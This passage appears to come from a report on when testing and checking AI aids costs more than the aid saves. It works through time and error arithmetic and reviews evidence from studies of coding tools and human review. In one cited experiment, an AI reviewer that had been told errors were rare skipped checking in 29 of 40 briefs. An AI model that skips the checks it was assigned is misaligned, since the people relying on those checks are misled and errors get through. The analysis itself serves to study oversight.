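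Written rules also don't guarantee monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten are a small share of more than 300 projects, so the survey shows that the gap exists but not how common it is.

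Another federal policy covers the content of language models' output. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes defence contract terms that give suppliers 15 business days to respond when officials report an output that seems untruthful or ideologically slanted. Contracting officials judge the evidence, relying mostly on the supplier's documents. A complaints process like this can reveal individual faults, but it doesn't measure how often a model fails.

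Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, argues that operators should be the main judges of military AI, and that Congress should require an assessment of their trust before a system is put into use. Operators are well placed to notice when an aid fails on a poor connection or adds to their workload. But their trust often doesn't match an aid's accuracy, so asking them whether they trust it can't replace counting its errors.

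### Retesting everything or only what changed

The argument for retesting every version in full is that retraining a model can change its answer to any case, whereas a programmer can often change one function in ordinary software and leave the rest alone. The defence manual warns that training on the same data twice may produce different models. An update meant to help elderly patients could make the aid worse for young ones, and a test on elderly patients alone would miss this.

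The main objection is that the evidence might never catch up with the updates. At 20 cases a day, it takes about 150 days to show that an aid fails less than once in 1,000 cases. With monthly updates, every version would be out of date before its test ended. If the institution held back each update until its test finished, staff would work for months with faults that developers had already fixed, and the institution would also have to pay for the repeated tests.

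Comparing the two versions on stored cases avoids much of this conflict. Suppose both answer 5,000 old yes-or-no cases and disagree on 100. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so experts can check the whole model by judging only the 100 disagreements, a fiftieth of the cases. If the new version is right in 70 of them and the old one in 30, the new version makes 40 fewer errors. If the old version was wrong in 2% of the 5,000 cases, the new one is wrong in 1.2%.

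Institutions should run every new version on all their stored cases and save slower tests for changes they can't assess that way. Rewording a screen doesn't change the aid's accuracy but may change which advice people follow, so it needs a test with operators. If institutions lower the alert threshold, they need to check that staff can handle the extra alerts. A new underlying language model needs another silent trial, because the stored cases are old and some of their outcomes depended on the previous version's advice.

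An urgent fix is the hardest case. If an aid recommends a dangerous dose about once a week, the old version would recommend about two more during a 15-day test of the repaired one. Releasing the repair untested could introduce a worse fault. If staff can still do the work without the aid, the hospital should switch it off until the test is finished.

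## When do testing and checking cost more than the aid saves?

Checking an aid's output cancels its benefit when the check takes nearly as long as doing the work unaided. Testing cancels the benefit when the aid handles too few cases, or changes too often, to save more time than the tests took. Skipping checks saves time overall only if the errors that get through are quick to fix. But if the aid is already better than present practice, waiting for more proof delays the improvement.

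### The time saved on one case

A simple account of the time is:

time saved per case = unaided time − aid's time − checking time − (share redone × time to redo)

Suppose an office worker takes 20 minutes to summarise a contract. An aid drafts the summary in 1 minute and the worker checks it in 8. The worker has to redo 10% of the summaries from scratch, which adds an average of 2 minutes per case. The aid therefore saves an average of 20 − 1 − 8 − 2 = 9 minutes per case. If the worker has to reread most of the contract and checking takes 18 minutes, the aid loses 1 minute per case. It saves time only when checking takes less than 17 minutes.

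The table assumes that a check catches every fault and that the worker's own summaries have none.

| Drafts the worker checks | Minutes saved per case | Faulty drafts used per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All, at 18 minutes each | −1 | 0 |
| All, at 8 minutes each | 9 | 0 |
| A random half, at 8 minutes each | 14 | 5 |
| None | 19 | 10 |

Checking a random half of the cases saves 14 minutes because checking then takes an average of 4 minutes per case and redoing takes an average of 1. The worker redoes fewer drafts only because half of the faulty ones go unnoticed.

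A better aid can't remove the time needed for checking. Even if the aid were instant and never wrong, a worker who still checked every draft for 8 minutes would work at most 2.5 times as fast as before. Review time also limits the time saved by an AI battle plan that takes under a minute to write but far longer to review.

### The cost of an error that gets through

The time account leaves out what happens after someone uses a faulty draft. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes reporting the price at which the decision to use an aid would change:

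break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per case / extra errors per case

Checking a random half of the drafts instead of all of them saves 5 minutes per case but lets through 0.05 more errors per case, so the two options take equal time overall if a faulty summary takes 100 minutes to correct later. If correction takes longer than that, the worker should check every draft. If it takes less, checking none saves the most time, because dropping the remaining checks has the same 100-minute threshold. Some checks are still useful, though, for noticing when the aid gets worse.

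Lijo applies the measure to an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes on average but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 people, so the model was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right. That seems unlikely for advice a client might act on.

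An institution can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop checking. Suppose a faulty summary causes 10 hours of extra work if nobody catches it and 20 minutes if the worker does. An 8-minute check then saves time on average if the aid is wrong in more than about 1.4% of drafts (8 / 580). Showing that the error rate is lower than that takes about 216 drafts without a fault, or 29 hours of checking, which is modest for an office that handles 20 drafts a day.

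People can also spend less time checking as an aid improves. In Lijo's mathematical model, someone who balances checking time against the harm from errors does this, so their final error rate is the same whether the aid is wrong 30% or 10% of the time. The better aid makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough that checking is no longer worth the time. The exact result depends on an assumption about how quickly people find errors, and Lijo did not test it on people.

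### Repaying the cost of testing

Testing is a fixed cost that each use of the aid helps to repay:

cases needed = hours of testing × 60 / minutes saved per case

If an office spends 1,000 staff hours testing the contract aid and gets back 9 minutes per case, it needs about 6,700 cases to recover those hours. At 20 cases a day, this takes 11 months.

If the developers release an update after every 3,000 cases and each update needs a full retest, the office never recovers its testing time, because each version saves 450 hours and takes 1,000 to test. A retest might take only 100 hours if the office can run the old and new versions on stored cases and examine only the cases where their outputs differ. The office would then recover all its testing time after 8,000 cases, while using the third version.

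Offices can also lower the break-even point by sharing the testing. If ten offices split the 1,000 hours and each spends another 50 testing the aid on its own contracts, each needs only 1,000 cases to break even. Each office still needs the local test because an aid that does well in one place can do badly in another.

### Measuring the cost of checking

GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to test its models, gives a rough measure of reviewing time. According to Lijo, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review someone else's attempt. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and reviewers preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If experts reviewed every draft, used the ones reviewers preferred and redid the rest from scratch, they would save about 44 minutes per task, making them 1.12 times as fast. If they could use every draft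 unchanged after reviewing it, they would be 3.56 times as fast.

OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time. Models newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, probably need less of their work redone. But as long as each review takes 109 minutes, no model could make this work more than 3.7 times as fast.

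*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimates how much of an aid's output a regulated financial firm would have to review to leave errors in no more than 1% of it. The study tested four language models, each working in three ways, on six kinds of document work, such as extracting fees from fund documents and checking whether account balances added up.

| How the model worked | Accuracy | Share a person must review | Average running time |
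|---|---|---|---|
| Just did the task | 96.2% | 100% | 9.7 seconds |
| Also cited sources and stated its confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 11.9 seconds |
| Then checked its own answers | 94.8% | 44% | 22.1 seconds |

Citations and confidence figures reduced the estimated amount of review because a person could start with the least confident answers and stop at a threshold. They did not make the models more accurate. Ahuja set each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, where errors stayed within the target in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task, or 16 of 20 with self-checking. The 44% figure is too low, because even someone who knew where the errors were would have had to review 47% of the self-checked output to meet the target.

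Nobody at a real firm reviewed these outputs, and the study measured what share would need review, not how long review would take. The 100% figure also follows partly from the method, which selected outputs for review only by the models' stated confidence. The models made no errors when extracting fixed fields, so a firm with that record could reasonably check fewer of those outputs even without confidence figures. On summaries of real filings, stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

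In the contract example, good confidence figures could greatly reduce the number of faulty drafts that get through. Suppose the half of the drafts with the lowest confidence figures contains nine of every ten faulty ones. Checking that half saves 13.2 minutes per case and lets through one faulty draft per 100. Checking a random half saves 14 minutes per case but lets through five per 100.

### Evidence from programming

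Most field evidence on checking comes from programming, where software records who wrote and reviewed each change. Coding tools write code rather than give advice, but a person usually still decides whether to use that code.

The best-known trial, now mainly of historical interest, was run between February and June 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the developers had expected to be 24% faster and afterwards still believed they had been 20% faster. Institutions should therefore time the work instead of asking staff how much time they saved.

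An aid that loses time on average can still save time on some tasks. Lijo calculates that METR's data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and that 47 new ones took 4% less, but both results are consistent with no change. The true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The first trial is therefore good evidence that an aid can slow skilled people down without their noticing, but not that current tools do.

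Time saved by one person can become extra work for another. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to the software that colleagues normally review before adding them.

| | Before the goal | End of the study |
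|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company kept up by having people review a smaller share. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

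The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the missing reviews would have found little, or the AI reviewers caught the serious faults. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show whether the software has become harder to maintain. The company saved reviewing time, but the study can't establish whether this will cause problems later.

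The size of the gain is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Comparing them with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months gives a rise in output of about 46%, but some stricter methods give a smaller one. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

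After companies introduced AI agents, which carry out programming tasks largely by themselves, the amount of code rose by 30%, but the rate at which companies completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly, according to a Harvard study of more than 700 companies described in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The average time from submitting a change to adding it to the software rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often. The features may have improved in ways the study's data don't capture.

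### Whether checking will fall further behind

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of producing work will keep falling faster than the cost of checking it. Computing power and stored knowledge lower the cost of producing work, while the cost of checking depends on people's time and on how long they must wait to learn whether the work was good. They note that people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they can judge in seconds. As AI takes on longer and riskier tasks, people will be able to afford to check a smaller share of what it can do.

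Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to use more unchecked work, because a firm keeps the time it saves while others bear much of the harm. In the contract example, dropping every check saves the office another 10 minutes per case. If a client loses 10 hours to each faulty summary, clients lose an average of 60 minutes per case. There may also be fewer good checkers, since junior staff learn to judge work partly by doing the routine tasks that AI now does.

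The argument would be wrong if checking became cheaper about as quickly as production. Researchers could test this by following one kind of work for several years, timing the checks and having independent auditors count the remaining errors. If checking time fell as fast as the cost of production and the error rate didn't rise, people would not be the bottleneck that Catalini and colleagues describe. The amount of finished work would also grow about as fast as raw output.

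So far, the evidence on finished work mostly supports them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found smaller gains in released software than in writing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard economic model where both start out equally important and human effort stays the same, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only about 26%.

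A report by METR on the AI company Anthropic offers contrary evidence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. AI research may also be easier to check than most work, because a new model's test scores give fairly quick feedback.

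The cost of production has not fallen to almost nothing either. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending per pull request on its main AI coding tool rose more than tenfold in under a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, at list prices, in October 2026. People may be buying harder work, so these figures don't refute the argument, but institutions should count the aid's price as well as staff time.

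AI could also do the checking, which Catalini and colleagues consider tempting but risky because one AI may share another's blind spots. Lijo tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs with planted errors. When it compared all nine figures in a brief with the companies' filings, it caught every error, and all 540 runs in the study cost $9.27 at list prices. But when Lijo told it that 3% of drafts were wrong and the true rate was 30%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure.

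AI checking therefore looks cheap and effective when a reliable source contains the right answer and someone makes sure the check happens, but it can also be wasteful. In another of Lijo's tests, a reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and found nothing to correct. The drafts and reviews together cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write the briefs alone. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that having an AI check every step of a coding agent's work cost 2.1 to 3.9 times as much as leaving the steps unchecked.

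### The cost of waiting for more proof

If an aid is already better than present practice, further testing leaves people with the worse method for longer. Kalra and Groves made this argument about self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for the research institute RAND. They modelled many possible futures and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. That result depends on the cars being safer at release, and on assumptions about how quickly they would spread and improve.

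More testing is still worthwhile if it is likely enough to prevent a greater harm:

chance of revealing a serious fault × harm prevented > benefit lost while waiting + cost of the test

Suppose a hospital's decision aid would save one life a month. Its developers think there is a 30% chance of a hidden fault that affects 1 in 200 cases and would cause ten deaths before anyone noticed. The hospital can test the aid silently on 600 cases a month. If the fault exists, a month of testing has a 95% chance of revealing it.

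| | First month of testing | Second month, if the first found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fault exists | 30% | 2% |
| Chance that the month's testing reveals it | 28.5% | 2% |
| Deaths that testing prevents, on average | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Deaths that the delay causes, on average | 1 | 1 |

The first month of testing is clearly worth the delay, but the second is not. If the fault would cause 100 deaths instead of ten, a second month would also be worthwhile because it would prevent two deaths on average, but a third would not. The same calculation works for money or staff time. At 20 cases a day, delaying the contract aid by a month loses 90 hours of savings, plus the hours spent on testing.

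The 30% is hard to justify, because developers can rarely measure the chance of a fault they haven't found. Instead of choosing an exact figure, an institution can work out how high the chance must be for testing to be worthwhile. In this example, a month of testing is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of revealing the fault. People who disagree about the exact chance may still agree on whether it is above 10%.

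Arguing against delay also requires evidence that the aid improves care, not just that it predicts well. Vendors have an interest in exaggerating the harm caused by delay.

Institutions can sometimes use an aid for some cases while they are still testing it. A randomised trial uses the aid for about half of the patients while measuring its effect, so only about half as much benefit is lost as if everyone waited. An office can first use its contract aid on small, standard agreements, where mistakes do little harm, and keep testing it on the rest.

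### Where the savings last

An aid is most likely to save time overall when people can check its output quickly. In the contract example, cutting the check from 18 minutes to 8 turns a loss of 1 minute into a saving of 9. techUK's *From AI pilot to operational use* describes a tool that Surrey County Council used on thousands of contracts. The tool linked each finding to the relevant clause so that reviewers could go straight to it. This is a sensible way to shorten checks, but the account comes from the supplier and gives no figures for the time saved.

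Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, recommends asking AI for small, well-defined pieces of work, because long outputs with several possible solutions take more effort to judge. The advice draws mostly on practitioners' opinions rather than measurements. Easier checking is worth more when several people rely on the same output, since each may have to check it, as *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out. If ten people read a summary and each spends 8 minutes checking it, references that halve the checking time save 40 minutes in total.

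Safely removing a check saves even more work than shortening it. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, most of the reduction in radiologists' reading came from having one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms.

The more similar cases an office handles, the sooner the aid saves as much time as its testing took. A staff that writes two large plans a month would need more than four years to make up for 1,000 hours of testing, even if the aid saved 10 hours on each plan. The contract office does so in 11 months while saving only 9 minutes per case, because it handles 20 cases a day.

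Testing is cheaper when outcomes are quick and clear. The National Hurricane Center already works out where each storm went, so scoring another model's track forecasts takes little extra work. By contrast, a hospital testing a sepsis model may have to pay doctors to review patients' records.

Updates matter most when the aid saves little time or each retest takes a long time. The contract office saves 450 hours over 3,000 cases, so it loses time on any version that takes more than 450 hours to test. It can skip minor updates and stay on a tested version, provided that the supplier allows this and the old version has no dangerous fault. It would miss some improvements, but an update that cut the share of redone drafts from 10% to 5% would save only 1 more minute per case, or 50 hours over 3,000 cases. The office would do better to wait for a larger improvement unless it could retest that update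 in less than 50 hours.
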